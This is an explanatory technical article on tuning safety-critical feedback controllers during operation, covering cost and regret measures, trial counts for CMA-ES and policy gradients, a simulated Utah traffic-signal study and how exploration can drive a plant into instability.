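# Tuning safety-critical controllers while they operate: sample cost, exploration risk and safe search

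## What it means to tune a controller while it is in service

A feedback controller is a device or program that measures what a physical system is doing and acts on that system to bring it closer to what its operators want. Examples include thermostats, cruise control, autopilots and traffic signals that respond to queues. Each has adjustable numbers, and engineers call choosing them tuning. Most tuning happens before a system enters service, in simulation or on a test bench. Tuning in service means changing the numbers while the system is operating. An algorithm tries new values, records the result and tries again. This is useful because no simulation matches the real machine exactly, and because machines wear and conditions change over time. But every trial takes operating time, and any bad values tried affect the people who depend on the system.

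### Feedback and its adjustable numbers

MIT's *Feedback Control*, a set of lecture slides from 2009, divides a control loop into four parts. The plant is the system under control, such as an engine, a chemical process or a vehicle. A sensor measures the plant, a controller turns the measurement into a command, and an actuator, such as a motor or a valve, carries out the command. In *Feedback Systems*, Åström and Murray (2006) describe an early example, the governor on Watt's steam engine. As the engine sped up, two spinning balls swung outward and a linkage closed the throttle, which slowed the engine and brought the balls back together. This is feedback because the engine's speed and the throttle each affected the other.

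The alternative is open-loop control, a fixed sequence of commands that does not depend on the measurements. It fails on plants that drift away from their target when left alone. According to the MIT slides, no input fixed in advance can stabilise an unstable linear plant.

The control law is the rule that turns measurements into commands, and its adjustable numbers are the controller parameters. The common PID controller has three, called gains, which multiply the present error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change. A setting is one choice of all the parameters together. The incumbent is the controller and setting already in service, and tuning is worth doing only if the result performs better. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) explains that reinforcement learning calls the controller a policy and maximises rewards where control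 engineers minimise costs. In that field, a trial is usually called an episode.

### The tuning problem

To compare settings, an engineer needs a number for how badly the plant behaved. Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, give a formulation that assumes almost nothing about the plant. Run it with setting θ for long enough to judge it, and compute a cost from the recorded measurements and commands. That run is a trial. Trial i returns

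J_i = J(θ_i) + ε_i

where J(θ) is the expected cost of the setting and ε_i is the luck of that particular trial, from disturbances or starting conditions. Tuning means finding the θ with the lowest J(θ) when only the noisy values J_i are available.

The cost formula is a design choice, and a careless one gives useless answers. Stenger and colleagues point out that if the cost counts only energy, the best setting has every gain at zero, so the controller does nothing. A realistic problem therefore adds a limit, written g(θ) ≤ g_max, on a quantity such as the largest tracking error or the temperature of a reactor.

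### A plant with one gain

A very small plant is enough to show how cost depends on a setting. Let x be the deviation from target, for instance a temperature error in a cooling system, and let it evolve in steps:

x(t+1) = 1.1 x(t) + u(t) + w(t)

Here u is the command and w is random noise with mean zero and variance 1. With no control, the deviation grows by 10% a step, so a deviation of 1 becomes about 117 after 50 steps. The control law is u = −k x, with a single gain k, which is currently 0.5.

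Substituting the law gives x(t+1) = (1.1 − k) x(t) + w(t). Each step multiplies the old deviation by 1.1 − k and adds new noise. Old disturbances die away only if that factor lies strictly between −1 and 1, so the loop is stable only for k strictly between 0.1 and 2.1. Within that range, the continuing noise keeps x from settling at zero, but the variance of x stays finite. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) call this property mean-square boundedness in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*.

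Let the cost of a step be x² + 0.1u², which penalises deviation and, at a tenth of the weight, effort. Since u = −k x, this equals (1 + 0.1k²)x². The long-run variance v of x must reproduce itself from one step to the next, so v = (1.1 − k)² v + 1, and hence v = 1/(1 − (1.1 − k)²). The expected cost per step is

J(k) = (1 + 0.1k²) / (1 − (1.1 − k)²)

| Gain k | Factor 1.1 − k | Expected cost J(k) | Excess over the minimum |
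|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.0 | unbounded | unbounded |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 5.28 | 4.17 |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 2.80 | 1.69 |
| 0.5 (incumbent) | 0.6 | 1.60 | 0.49 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.25 | 0.14 |
| 1.01 (best) | 0.09 | 1.11 | 0 |
| 1.5 | −0.4 | 1.46 | 0.35 |
| 1.8 | −0.7 | 2.60 | 1.49 |
| 2.0 | −0.9 | 7.37 | 6.26 |
| 2.05 | −0.95 | 14.6 | 13.5 |
| 2.1 | −1.0 | unbounded | unbounded |

The cost is fairly flat in the middle of the range, staying less than a third above its minimum for k between 0.7 and 1.5. Then it climbs very fast, nearly tripling from k = 1.8 to 2.0 and nearly doubling again by 2.05. Measurements from the flat part give little indication of this rise. For example, a parabola drawn through the exact costs at 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 predicts a cost of 2.6 at k = 2.0, where the true cost is 7.4.

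The steep edge does not depend on the chosen numbers. *Towards a Theoretical Foundation of Policy Optimization for Learning Control Policies* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) surveys the theory for linear plants with quadratic costs of this kind, where the cost goes to infinity as the gains approach the edge of the stable region. *Hidden Star-Convexity in Policy Optimization for Gain-Scheduled LQR* (Shakeri, Baranyi and Mesbahi, 2026) establishes the same for controllers whose gains vary with operating conditions, such as an aircraft's airspeed. A rising cost is therefore at least a sign of danger. But Hu and colleagues note that when the controller must also keep a margin of robustness against modelling errors, the cost may stay finite right up to the limit, and then a falling cost no longer shows that the setting is acceptable.

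Noise makes these effects harder to detect. If w is normally distributed and a trial lasts 100 steps, the incumbent's measured cost varies around 1.60 with a standard deviation of about 0.33, while the largest possible improvement is 0.49.

### A limit on the final setting or on every trial

The limit g can apply only to the final setting or to every trial. If it applies only to the final setting, the algorithm may break it during the search. It can try k = 2.0, record the bad result and look elsewhere, and each violation helps to locate the boundary. If the limit applies to every trial, the algorithm has to judge whether a setting meets it before running that setting. Stenger and colleagues give the example of a maximum overshoot, which can apply to the finished controller alone or to every controller tried along the way.

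The stricter demand is far harder to meet, as the small plant already shows. Data from settings already tried give no information about an untried one unless the engineer assumes something about how quickly g can change in between, and the parabola above was an assumption of this kind that proved wrong. The search also has to start from a setting that respects the limit, usually the incumbent, and expand through settings that the engineer has good grounds to consider safe, which the literature calls the "safe set". The risk also accumulates over repeated trials. A 1% chance of violation may be tolerable for one final setting, but 100 independent trials at 1% each have a 63% chance of producing at least one violation.

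This difficulty does not arise when the engineer can calculate the limit from a formula beforehand. Anyone who knew the factor 1.1 exactly could calculate the range from 0.1 to 2.1 and stay within it. The problem is hard when the limit can be found only by running the plant. One compromise is to allow the algorithm a fixed number of violations. Many projects impose no formal limit. Of the 110 hardware studies that Stenger and colleagues reviewed, 57 used the plain formulation, 10 dealt with unknown constraints and 16 with safe exploration.

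### Two transients, two kinds of regret

The word "transient" causes confusion in this subject. To a control engineer, the transient response is how the plant moves between steady states within one trial. If the small plant starts at a deviation of 10 and noise is ignored, k = 0.5 reduces the deviation to 6, 3.6 and 2.2 over the next three steps. With k = 0.2 it falls more slowly, to 9 and then 8.1. With k = 2.0 it shrinks at that same slow rate but changes sign at each step, going to −9, 8.1 and −7.3. Each of these responses is a property of a single setting. Tuning-period performance is how the plant performs over the days or weeks in which the algorithm is changing settings, and it depends on which settings the algorithm tries. A search can end with a setting that has an excellent transient response even if the plant performed very badly during a month of tuning.

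Two measures of regret keep these apart. Write J* for the lowest achievable expected cost. Simple regret is the shortfall of the setting that the algorithm recommends after n trials:

r_n = J(recommended setting) − J*

Cumulative regret adds up the shortfall of every setting tried on the way:

R_n = [J(θ_1) − J*] + [J(θ_2) − J*] + … + [J(θ_n) − J*]

Suppose that two searches each run five trials on the small plant, without noise. The first moves up from the incumbent in small steps (0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0), and the second spreads its trials evenly (0.2, 0.65, 1.1, 1.55, 2.0). The best settings they find are 1.0 and 1.1. The difference in simple regret is negligible, at about 0.0001 for the first and 0.01 for the second, but their cumulative regrets are 0.48 and 11.1.

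The difference may not matter on a test bench, where nobody is using the output. Stenger and colleagues recommend the cumulative measure for online tuning because the output is in use during the trials. The measure can also be used to calculate how long it takes to make up for a bad trial. A single trial at k = 2.0 scores 5.8 worse than the incumbent, while the best setting scores 0.49 better than the incumbent per trial. The plant must therefore run at the best setting for about twelve trials to make up for the one at k = 2.0.

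On real hardware, J* is unknown. Two methods that run for the same number of trials can still be compared by their summed observed costs, because subtracting J* would change both sums by the same amount. Cost can also be measured relative to a reference setting. *Fast Non-Episodic Adaptive Tuning of Robot Controllers with Online Policy Optimization* (2025) does this for a flying robot that starts with its feedback gains halved and then tracks an aggressive figure-8. The paper's "quasi-regret" is the accumulated cost difference from parameters that an expert had tuned by hand. For a plant in service, the obvious reference is the incumbent setting, and a negative total then means that the plant has accumulated less cost with tuning than it would have without it. Any such sum can still hide one dangerous trial among many good ones, so violations need to be counted separately.

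### Searching without a model

Black-box search uses only the settings it has tried and the performance measured for each. It picks a setting, runs a trial, records the result and uses the record to pick again. It needs no model of the plant and no access to the control law, so it can tune a proprietary controller as long as somebody can change the parameters and measure the outcome. Without a model of the plant, it also starts with no information about which settings are dangerous, unless the engineer restricts the range or builds that knowledge in. Search methods differ mainly in how they use the record. An evolution strategy, for example, samples a group of settings around a centre and moves the centre towards the better ones.

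A Gaussian process is a statistical model that uses the results of past trials to predict the cost of untried settings. The engineer begins with a typical cost, a spread around it and a rule, called the kernel, for how the correlation between two settings' costs falls with the distance between them. Each trial then updates the predictions for all settings, most strongly for those nearby. Suppose the initial guess for the small plant is a cost of 2 with a standard deviation of 1, and one noisy trial of the incumbent, k = 0.5, returns 1.60 (noise variance 0.11). Under a common bell-shaped kernel with a length scale of 0.8, the costs at k = 0.9 and k = 0.5 have a correlation of 0.88, so the predicted mean at k = 0.9 falls to 1.68 and the standard deviation to 0.55. At k = 2.2 the correlation is only 0.10, so the mean stays at 1.96 and the standard deviation at almost 1. These figures come from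 the model, and their accuracy depends on how well the kernel describes the plant.

Bayesian optimisation uses both the mean and the standard deviation to choose the next trial. One simple rule picks the setting with the lowest mean minus β standard deviations, where a larger β gives more weight to uncertainty. With β = 2, k = 0.9 scores 0.59 and k = 2.2 scores −0.03, so the rule ranks k = 2.2 above k = 0.9 even though k = 2.2 is unstable. This happens because the rule doesn't account for stability and treats a setting about which little is known as one that might be very good.

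### What a bad trial can do

The most obvious harm is instability. Åström and Murray warn that feedback, wrongly applied, can produce oscillations or even runaway behaviour in a plant. A stable loop can also do damage, because large gains turn small errors into large commands and feedback passes measurement noise into the system, a drawback listed in *Feedback Fundamentals* (Åström, 2019). The small plant is still stable at k = 2.0, but its mean-square command is 21, against 0.39 at the incumbent. Commands over fifty times as large by that measure will wear a real valve or motor, and according to the MIT slides, excessive control action can saturate actuators or break them.

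Loss of service is more common. A process that swings too widely produces scrap, and an operator or an automatic cut-out may stop the trial. The plant is then idle, and the algorithm may not get a cost value to learn from.

People can get hurt too. The MIT slides describe integrator windup, in which something holds the plant back while the controller keeps accumulating error. When the plant is released, the accumulated command drives it far past its target, and the slides record that this has caused damage and injury. *Respect the unstable* (Stein, 2003) reports that inadequate control of inherently unstable systems with limited actuators has led to deaths. The small plant shows how limited actuators make instability dangerous. If its actuator can deliver at most 5 units per step, a deviation above 50 grows by more than 5 each step even before noise is added. No command within the actuator's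 range can then bring it back, so restoring the incumbent setting at that point does not help.

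## How many trials evolution strategies and policy gradients need

The harm to a plant during tuning depends partly on how many trials the search takes. Evolution strategies and policy gradients take many because they have to work out from noisy results which way to move the parameters. A single result contains very little information about direction, so both methods average over many trials. Before starting, an engineer can estimate roughly how much averaging a problem will need.

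### What one update of CMA-ES costs

CMA-ES stands for covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy. Hansen (2016), in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, sets out the full algorithm. It keeps a normal distribution over settings, with a mean m, a step size σ and a covariance matrix C. The mean is the current best guess. The step size fixes how widely the samples spread around it, and the covariance matrix fixes the shape of the spread, so that the search can take long steps along some combinations of parameters and short ones along others. One update, or generation, has five steps:

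1. Draw λ settings θ_i = m + σ y_i, where each y_i comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance C, and run a trial with each.
2. Sort the settings by measured cost.
3. Move m to a weighted average of the better half, with the largest weight on the best setting.
4. Compare a running sum of recent moves of the mean with the length that random moves would give. A longer sum means that successive moves pointed the same way, so σ goes up. A shorter one means that they cancelled out, so σ goes down.
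5. Stretch C along the directions of the steps that did well, both in this generation and over recent ones.

Hansen's default group size is λ = 4 + ⌊3 ln n⌋ for n parameters, which gives 4 for the small plant with its single gain. Suppose the search starts at the incumbent, m = 0.5, with σ = 0.3, and draws the gains 0.23, 0.44, 0.62 and 0.89. Their expected costs are 4.13, 1.81, 1.35 and 1.13. The default weights on the best two are 0.80 and 0.20, so the mean moves to 0.80 × 0.89 + 0.20 × 0.62 = 0.84. This lowers the expected cost from 1.60 at the incumbent to 1.15. But the plant had to run four trials first, at an average expected cost of 2.1, well above the incumbent's.

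The search can't move until the whole group has finished, because it ranks each trial against the others. Noise also causes ranking errors. With trials of 100 steps, it would put the gains 0.44 and 0.62 in the wrong order about one time in six.

Smaller groups don't help much. Hansen notes that progress per trial is roughly the same for any reasonable group size, and warns against going below the default because very small groups do badly. The number of parameters, n, matters more. On the easiest possible cost function, a perfectly round bowl without noise, a well-tuned evolution strategy shrinks its steps by a factor of about 1.28 every n trials. The steps have to shrink in proportion to the remaining distance to the minimum, so reducing that distance tenfold takes about 9.2n trials. That is 92 trials for 10 parameters and about 3,200 for 352.

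Real cost functions rarely have round contours, so the covariance matrix has to adapt to their shape. For 352 parameters, the matrix has 62,128 separate entries. A small group of trials provides little information about so many entries, so each generation changes the matrix only slightly. By Hansen's rule of thumb, the matrix's memory extends over roughly n²/μ_eff generations, where μ_eff is the effective number of samples behind each move of the mean, usually about a quarter of the group. With 352 parameters and the default group of 21, this comes to about 20,000 generations, or some 420,000 trials. Learning a single dominant direction takes far fewer trials, a number proportional to n. A restart discards the learned shape. In the pseudocode of *The Modular CMA-ES* (2026), each restart sets the covariance matrix C back to the identity matrix.

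Noise is a harder problem, and Hansen reports that the step-size rule fails to find good step sizes when the cost is very noisy. One remedy is to sample further from the mean while moving the mean by the same amount as before. This makes differences between settings easier to distinguish from the noise, but it requires trying more extreme settings on the plant.

Gissler (2026), in *Linear convergence of evolution strategies to local minima*, proves that a simplified evolution strategy converges linearly if it starts close enough to a local minimum with a small enough step size. The distance to the minimum then shrinks by a roughly constant factor per generation, so each further digit of accuracy takes about the same number of trials. The probability of such convergence rises towards one as the starting distance and step size shrink. But the strategy has no covariance adaptation, and it ranks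 settings by their exact costs. On a plant, the costs of neighbouring settings soon differ by less than the noise. The ranking is then close to random, and there is no reason to expect the constant rate to continue.

### Smaller exploration, more trials

Policy gradients use slopes where evolution strategies use ranks. The simplest way to measure a slope is to run a pair of trials at distance d on either side of the current gain k and divide the difference in cost by the distance between them:

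g = [J_1(k + d) − J_2(k − d)] / (2d)

Let s be the standard deviation of the noise in one trial. The difference between two independent trials has variance 2s², and dividing by 2d divides the variance by 4d², which leaves s²/(2d²). Averaging over N pairs divides it again by N. For the average to have a standard error of e, the search needs

N = s² / (2d²e²)

pairs. With s = e = 0.2, that is 13 pairs at d = 0.2 and 50 at d = 0.1. Halving the exploration quadruples the number of trials. This is the basic trade between safety and sample cost: a setting close to the incumbent is less likely to do harm, but its result is also harder to tell apart from the incumbent's.

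For the small plant at k = 0.9, close to the best gain, the trade looks like this:

| Distance d | Pairs | Trials | Highest expected cost tried | Extra cost over all trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13 | 26 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 50 | 100 | 1.17 | 1.4 |
| 0.05 | 200 | 400 | 1.14 | 1.4 |

The last column adds up how much worse the trials were than running at k = 0.9 throughout. This total hardly changes because, near the bottom of the curve, the extra loss from each pair grows as d² while the number of pairs falls as 1/d². Cautious exploration therefore spreads about the same total loss over more trials and makes the worst of them milder, which is very useful if a limit applies to every trial. However, it also delays the improvement. Each further trial spent measuring at the incumbent, k = 0.5, forgoes an improvement of up to 0.49.

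The formula accounts only for noise. The bend in the cost curve between the two trial points also causes an error in the slope estimate, and running more trials doesn't reduce it. At k = 0.5 the true slope is −2.85, but the average estimate would converge to −3.89 with pairs at d = 0.2 and to −3.05 with pairs at d = 0.1. So where the curve is steep, an accurate slope still requires a small d and many trials.

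Now suppose there are n parameters. An engineer who varies them one at a time needs N pairs for each, or nN in total. Varying all of them at once, in random directions, takes the same number. Each pair then gives information about every slope, but if the overall distance from the current setting has to stay at d, each parameter can move by only d/√n. Putting that into the formula multiplies the number of pairs by n. For 352 parameters with the same noise and accuracy, the result is 8,800 trials at d = 0.2 and 35,200 at d = 0.1.

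Practical methods take many small steps, each based on a rougher estimate of the slope than this, and rely on the errors cancelling out. This spreads the averaging over the whole search but doesn't remove the need for it.

### Policy gradients and PPO

Most reinforcement learning adds randomness to the commands and leaves the parameters alone during a trial. On the small plant the control law becomes u = −k x + η, where η is fresh random noise with standard deviation σ_u at each step. The slope estimate from one trial of T steps is

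g = (1/T) Σ_t (−η_t x_t / σ_u²) G_t

where G_t is the total cost from step t to the end of the trial. The factor in brackets is the score, meaning the rate at which the log-probability of the command changes with k. Say x is positive and the noise pushed the command above −k x. Raising k would make such a command less likely, so its score is negative. If high costs followed, the term pulls the estimated slope down, and a step against the slope then raises the gain. Tu and Recht (2018), in *The Gap Between Model-Based and Model-Free Methods on the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, analyse this estimator under its usual name, REINFORCE.

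The estimate is right on average but extremely noisy, because nearly all of G_t comes from disturbances other than η_t, both before and after it. Dividing by σ_u² makes the estimate noisier still when the exploration noise is small. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline, a prediction of G_t from the state x_t. Because the baseline doesn't depend on η_t, subtracting it removes much of the variance without changing the average. Using the advantage, the expected effect of this one command on all later costs, is even better.

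In a rough calculation for the small plant, with k = 0.5 and trials of 100 steps, setting σ_u = 0.2 raises the average cost by about 4%. The true slope is about −3.

| What multiplies the score | Standard deviation from one trial | Trials for a standard error of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| All later cost | 65 | 100,000 |
| Later cost minus its exact prediction | 15 | 6,000 |
| Exact advantage | 1 | 25 |

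Halving σ_u would quadruple the first two counts, so safer exploration again requires more trials. The third count would barely change, but anyone who could calculate the exact advantage would already know the plant and could calculate the best gain directly. Real algorithms train a second function, the critic, to estimate these quantities from the same trials, so their performance depends on the quality of the critic. For comparison, changing the gain itself by 0.1 in either direction would give the same accuracy in fewer than 200 pairs.

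Plain policy gradients also waste data. The estimate is valid only for the policy that produced the commands, so after one update the algorithm has to discard its data and collect more. Proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, takes several steps on each batch. For every recorded command it computes the ratio r of the command's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one, and it maximises the average of

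min( r A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

Here A is the estimated advantage, with positive values being good, and clip keeps r between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, where ε is often 0.2. With that ε, if a command turned out well (A = 1) and the new policy has made it 1.5 times as likely, the expression equals 1.2, and making the command even more likely doesn't increase it. If a command turned out badly (A = −1) and has become 1.5 times as likely, the clip doesn't apply. The expression equals −1.5, and making the command less likely increases it. The clip removes the incentive for large changes but doesn't prevent them, which matters when engineers rely on it for safety.

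It also limits how fast the gain can change. On the small plant with σ_u = 0.2, a typical deviation of 1.25 and a command one standard deviation from the old mean, a change in gain of about 0.03 brings the ratio to 1.2. At that rate, going from k = 0.5 to 1.0 takes about 17 batches. Halving the exploration noise halves the change per batch and doubles the number of batches, and each batch must be larger to give an equally good estimate.

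### A traffic signal in Utah

A well-documented traffic signal study illustrates the complaint that these methods are too slow and too disruptive for a plant in service. In *Learning an Interpretable Traffic Signal Control Policy*, Ault, Hanna and Sharon (2020) tuned a simulated signal with several learning algorithms and recorded its performance during tuning. They used the traffic simulator SUMO and vehicle counts from Utah's transport department to model the intersection of State Street and East 4500 South in Murray, Utah, which typically handles more than 50,000 vehicles a day.

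The control law scores each permitted combination of green lights, using inputs such as the number of stopped vehicles, their waiting time and the speed of approaching traffic. The combination with the highest score gets the green. Each input has a weight and an exponent, which makes 352 parameters across the 11 combinations. The researchers chose this form so that a traffic engineer could read and adjust it, unlike a neural network. Each trial covered one day from 7 a.m. to 9 p.m., and they repeated three recorded days with low, medium and high demand. The baseline was the simulator's standard actuated controller, which extends or ends a green according to the vehicles it detects.

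CMA-ES used 24 days of traffic for each update. At medium demand it did worse than the actuated controller for at least 25 updates, or 600 days, and took nearly 4,000 more days, about 11 years, to settle. During that time some settings failed to clear the traffic by the end of the simulation. But the final setting was excellent and performed about as well as a neural-network controller on all three days.

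| Method | Days to match the actuated controller, low and medium demand | High demand |
|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | at least 600 (medium) | similar trend |
| PPO | about 15 | never |
| Q-learning variant | passed it after 1 | 20 |

PPO improved smoothly but stopped improving at a worse result, and at high demand it never matched the actuated controller. The best of the readable controllers that learned during operation came from a variant of Q-learning, which learns to predict the future reward of each possible action. A neural network learned the predictions, and the readable control law learned to pick the action the network rated highest. This readable controller cut delay by up to 19.4% compared with the actuated controller.

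Much of the gap comes from how the methods use a day of traffic. CMA-ES reduces each 14-hour day to a single number. The signal can change every three seconds, so a day contains up to 16,800 decisions, and PPO and Q-learning can learn from each one. The Q-learning variant also stored 100,000 past decisions and reused them repeatedly.

The CMA-ES figure is roughly what one would expect for 352 parameters. Even on a perfectly bowl-shaped objective, that many parameters need about 3,200 trials for each tenfold reduction in distance to the optimum. The whole search had fewer than 200 updates, about 1% of what it would take to learn a full covariance matrix, so it can have found only a few important directions. The configuration may have made the search worse, because Ault and colleagues give a population size of 12, while Hansen's default for 352 parameters is 21. They also count 24 days per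 update rather than 12 without explaining why, though running each setting for two days would account for the difference.

Other details affect how far the results carry over. Q-learning needed 20 days at high demand, which is also when the researchers switched off the random actions that had made up 5% of its choices. The figure may therefore reflect how much those actions hurt performance more than how fast it learned. The baseline was a generic controller with a maximum green of 300 seconds, not the timing that engineers had worked out for this intersection, and a better-tuned baseline would have been harder to beat. Each search also ran repeatedly on the same day's demand. Demand on a real street varies from day to day, which adds noise and should increase the number of trials needed.

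The danger was also limited from the start, because no setting could give green to conflicting traffic movements and the yellow lights came on automatically. A bad setting could cause delay and gridlock, but it could not send cars into each other's path. Many plants have no equivalent protection.

### What has changed since

*Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) criticises comparing learned traffic-signal controllers with fixed-time signals when actuated control is the normal practice. Ault and colleagues found a 19.4% reduction in delay against actuated control, while earlier work they cite reported reductions of up to 73% against fixed timing. *Systematic Analyses of Reinforcement Learning Controllers in Signalized Urban Corridors* (2026) names two remaining obstacles to use on real roads: demand outside the range that a controller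 met in training, and the need to train from scratch for each new network. To address the second, it proposes that all junctions share one set of parameters. If that works, a city would need to collect training samples only once and not for every intersection, but the evidence so far comes from early experiments.

The number of samples needed remains an open problem in reinforcement learning more widely. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), a survey of statistical challenges, describes a substantial gap between research and deployment. It treats practical use as a cycle in which a system learns while it operates, analysts study the data between deployments, and a revised system then goes into service. Much of the learning in this cycle happens while nothing new is being tried, whereas the search in the Utah study was continuous. Schoellig and colleagues still describe model-free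 reinforcement learning as "data hungry", and list Bayesian optimisation as needing only a few runs on the hardware. So the 2020 counts do not necessarily apply to every current algorithm, but the reasons behind them still hold.

### The theory for linear plants

The clearest theory of trial counts is for the linear-quadratic regulator, which means controlling a linear plant with a quadratic cost. The small plant is the simplest case of this problem. Vernade and colleagues explain that the best control law is linear and that anyone who knows the plant can calculate it from the Riccati equation. Because the right answer is known, researchers use the problem to test how many trials a method needs to find it.

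It was unclear for a long time whether policy gradients would find the best gains for a linear quadratic regulator, because the cost is not a convex function of the gains and a search might get stuck. Fazel, Ge and colleagues (2018) proved in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator* that they do, from any starting gain that stabilises the plant. The proof relies on gradient dominance, which means that the excess cost of a setting is at most a constant times the square of the slope there, so a setting with zero slope must be the best one. The paper also shows that when slopes are estimated from simulated trajectories, the number of samples needed grows only polynomially.

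Polynomial growth can still be steep. Song, Gros and Iannelli (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Model-Free Policy Gradient Methods for Stochastic LQR via Robust Linear Regression*, trace how bounds on the number of samples improved, where ε is the acceptable excess cost. The first analyses gave a bound proportional to 1/ε⁴, later work reduced it to 1/ε², and a 2025 result reached 1/ε. Cutting ε to a tenth multiplies these bounds by 10,000, 100 and 10, respectively.

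The pair formula helps to explain the exponents. By gradient dominance, an excess cost of ε corresponds to a slope accuracy e of about √ε. If d also shrinks as √ε to limit the error from curvature, the count s²/(2d²e²) grows as 1/ε². If both trials in a pair meet exactly the same disturbances, most of the noise cancels in the subtraction and the rest shrinks with d, so the d² drops out and the count grows only as 1/ε. *On the Robustness of Derivative-free Methods for Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2025) gives the same two rates, up to logarithms, for estimates from one evaluation and from two. In *Derivative-Free Methods for Policy Optimization* (2018), Malik, Pananjady and colleagues recommend two evaluations when available. A simulator can replay the same disturbances by reusing its random seed. A real plant's disturbances, such as a morning's traffic, can't be replayed, so searches of this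 kind on a real plant will probably need a number of trials that grows as 1/ε².

The newest bounds reach 1/ε partly by changing what counts as a sample. Song and colleagues collect one dataset and use it for every update, whereas comparable methods gather new data each time. But each data point in their analysis records a single step from a randomly drawn state with a randomly drawn command. A laboratory can sometimes arrange this, but an operator can't place a working chemical reactor in random states. The method also requires knowing or estimating the covariance of the noise. *Sample Complexity of Linear Quadratic Regulator Without Initial Stability* (2025) drops another restriction, that the search start from a stabilising gain. That matters less for a plant in service, where the existing controller should already keep it stable.

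Using a model reduces the number of trials far more than any of these refinements. Suppose an engineer knows that the small plant is linear and that a command of 1 moves x by 1, but doesn't know the factor 1.1. One ordinary trial of 100 steps at the incumbent gain can estimate the factor to within about 0.08. The gain calculated from that estimate would have a cost that is, on average, less than 0.01 above that of the best gain. So one trial without exploration recovers nearly all of the available improvement of 0.49, provided the engineer is right about the form of the plant.

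Tu and Recht made this comparison precise for plants with n states and d inputs (d here is a number of inputs, not a distance) over trials of T steps. Their model-based method applies random commands, fits the plant's equations by least squares and calculates the controller from the fit. With N trials, its excess cost falls as nd/N, and they show that no method can improve on how this depends on n and d. The figures for policy gradients are lower bounds on the excess cost:

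| Method | Excess cost after N trials grows as |
|---|---|
| Model-based | nd / N |
| Policy gradient, no real baseline | T²dn³ / N |
| Policy gradient, exact value baseline | Tdn² / N |
| Policy gradient, exact advantage | d²n / N |

For 10 states, 3 inputs and 100 steps, the first two rows differ by a factor of a million, ignoring constants. An exact value baseline reduces that factor to a thousand, and the exact advantage reduces it to 3. This matches the result for the small plant, where the choice of baseline mattered most. The comparison favours policy gradients, because Tu and Recht give them the true value and advantage functions without counting the samples needed to estimate them.

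But its bounds apply only in the limit of many trials, to costs with no penalty on commands and plants that are stable without control. The stability condition matters for tuning in service because the model-based method switches off feedback while it collects data, and the small plant is unstable without feedback. An engineer would have to keep the incumbent controller running and add noise to its commands. If the real plant isn't linear, the fitted model may also lead to the wrong controller however much data it has, while a model-free search keeps responding to the costs it measures.

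Other results bound the cumulative regret over T steps of operation. In 2018, Tu and Recht cited model-based methods whose regret grows as √T, while the best model-free bound they reported was slightly worse than T^(2/3). *Model-Free Output Feedback Stabilization via Policy Gradient Methods* (2026) cites an online policy gradient method that also achieves √T. At that rate, a plant that runs four times as long accumulates twice the regret, so the average regret per step halves. The growth rates now match, but Tu and Recht note that nearly all the model-based regret bounds do not show how their constants depend on the plant, and in their own comparison the size of the plant accounted for much of the difference.

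## How exploration reaches harmful settings

The number of trials determines how long a plant runs with experimental settings. How badly the plant behaves during those trials depends on how the search chooses the settings. Evolution strategies, policy gradients, Bayesian optimisation and adaptive control can all move the settings outside the stable range, even when they work as designed.

### Sampling past the edge

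An evolution strategy samples candidates from a normal distribution, which has no upper or lower limit. The small plant is stable only for gains between 0.1 and 2.1. Suppose the search starts at the incumbent, k = 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Then 21% of candidates fall below the stable range, whose lower edge is 0.8 standard deviations away, and less than 0.1% fall above it, since the upper edge is 3.2 standard deviations away. In a group of 12 candidates, the chance of at least one unstable setting is 1 − 0.79¹² = 94%. With a standard deviation of 0.2, 2.3% of candidates are unstable, and the chance of at least one in a group of 12 is 24%.

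The risk grows quickly with the number of gains. For example, in a trial of ten separate loops like this one, each with its own independently sampled gain, a single unstable loop would spoil the trial.

| Standard deviation | One gain: unstable candidates | One gain: at least one in 12 | Ten gains: unstable candidates | Ten gains: at least one in 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 21% | 94% | 91% | almost 100% |
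| 0.2 | 2.3% | 24% | 21% | 94% |
| 0.14 | 0.2% | 2.5% | 2.1% | 23% |

Tuning ten gains with the narrower spread, which was fairly safe for one, is as dangerous as tuning one gain with the wide spread. Reducing the narrower spread to 0.14 brings the risk back down, but it also roughly doubles the number of trials, according to the pair formula. In a real controller the gains interact, so the true risk may be higher or lower than these figures.

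Some unstable candidates diverge much faster than others. At k = 0, a deviation grows about 117-fold in 50 steps. With the wide spread, 16% of candidates have a negative gain, which pushes the plant further in the direction it is already going. At k = −0.5, for example, a deviation grows 110-fold in ten steps.

CMA-ES also changes the spread of its samples. Its step size grows after a run of moves in the same direction, so the search may widen just when it is making good progress. For example, if the mean has reached 0.84, 8% of candidates are unstable at a standard deviation of 0.5, and 13% at 0.6. Ranking doesn't correct this quickly, because a setting that makes the plant unstable and one that is merely below average both have zero weight in the next mean. Ault and colleagues blamed such extreme sampled values for the unacceptable delays in their traffic simulation.

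### A single bad update

On a linear plant, the noise that policy gradients add to the commands acts like an extra disturbance and doesn't affect stability, but the update that follows is more dangerous.

At k = 0.5 the slope of the cost is about −3. With a learning rate of 0.1, an update based on the exact slope would move the gain to 0.8, a clear improvement. But a slope estimate from one trial has a standard deviation of about 15, even when the baseline predicts later cost exactly, so the change in gain has a standard deviation of 1.5. If the errors are roughly normal, the new gain has a 51% chance of being unstable. Averaging over 25 trials lowers that chance to about 1%.

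Near the edge of the stable range, the cost curve is so steep that even an exact slope can lead to a harmful setting. At k = 0.2 the slope is about −50, so the same learning rate raises the gain by 5, to 5.2, far beyond the upper edge. In the linear model, the deviation then changes sign and roughly quadruples at every step.

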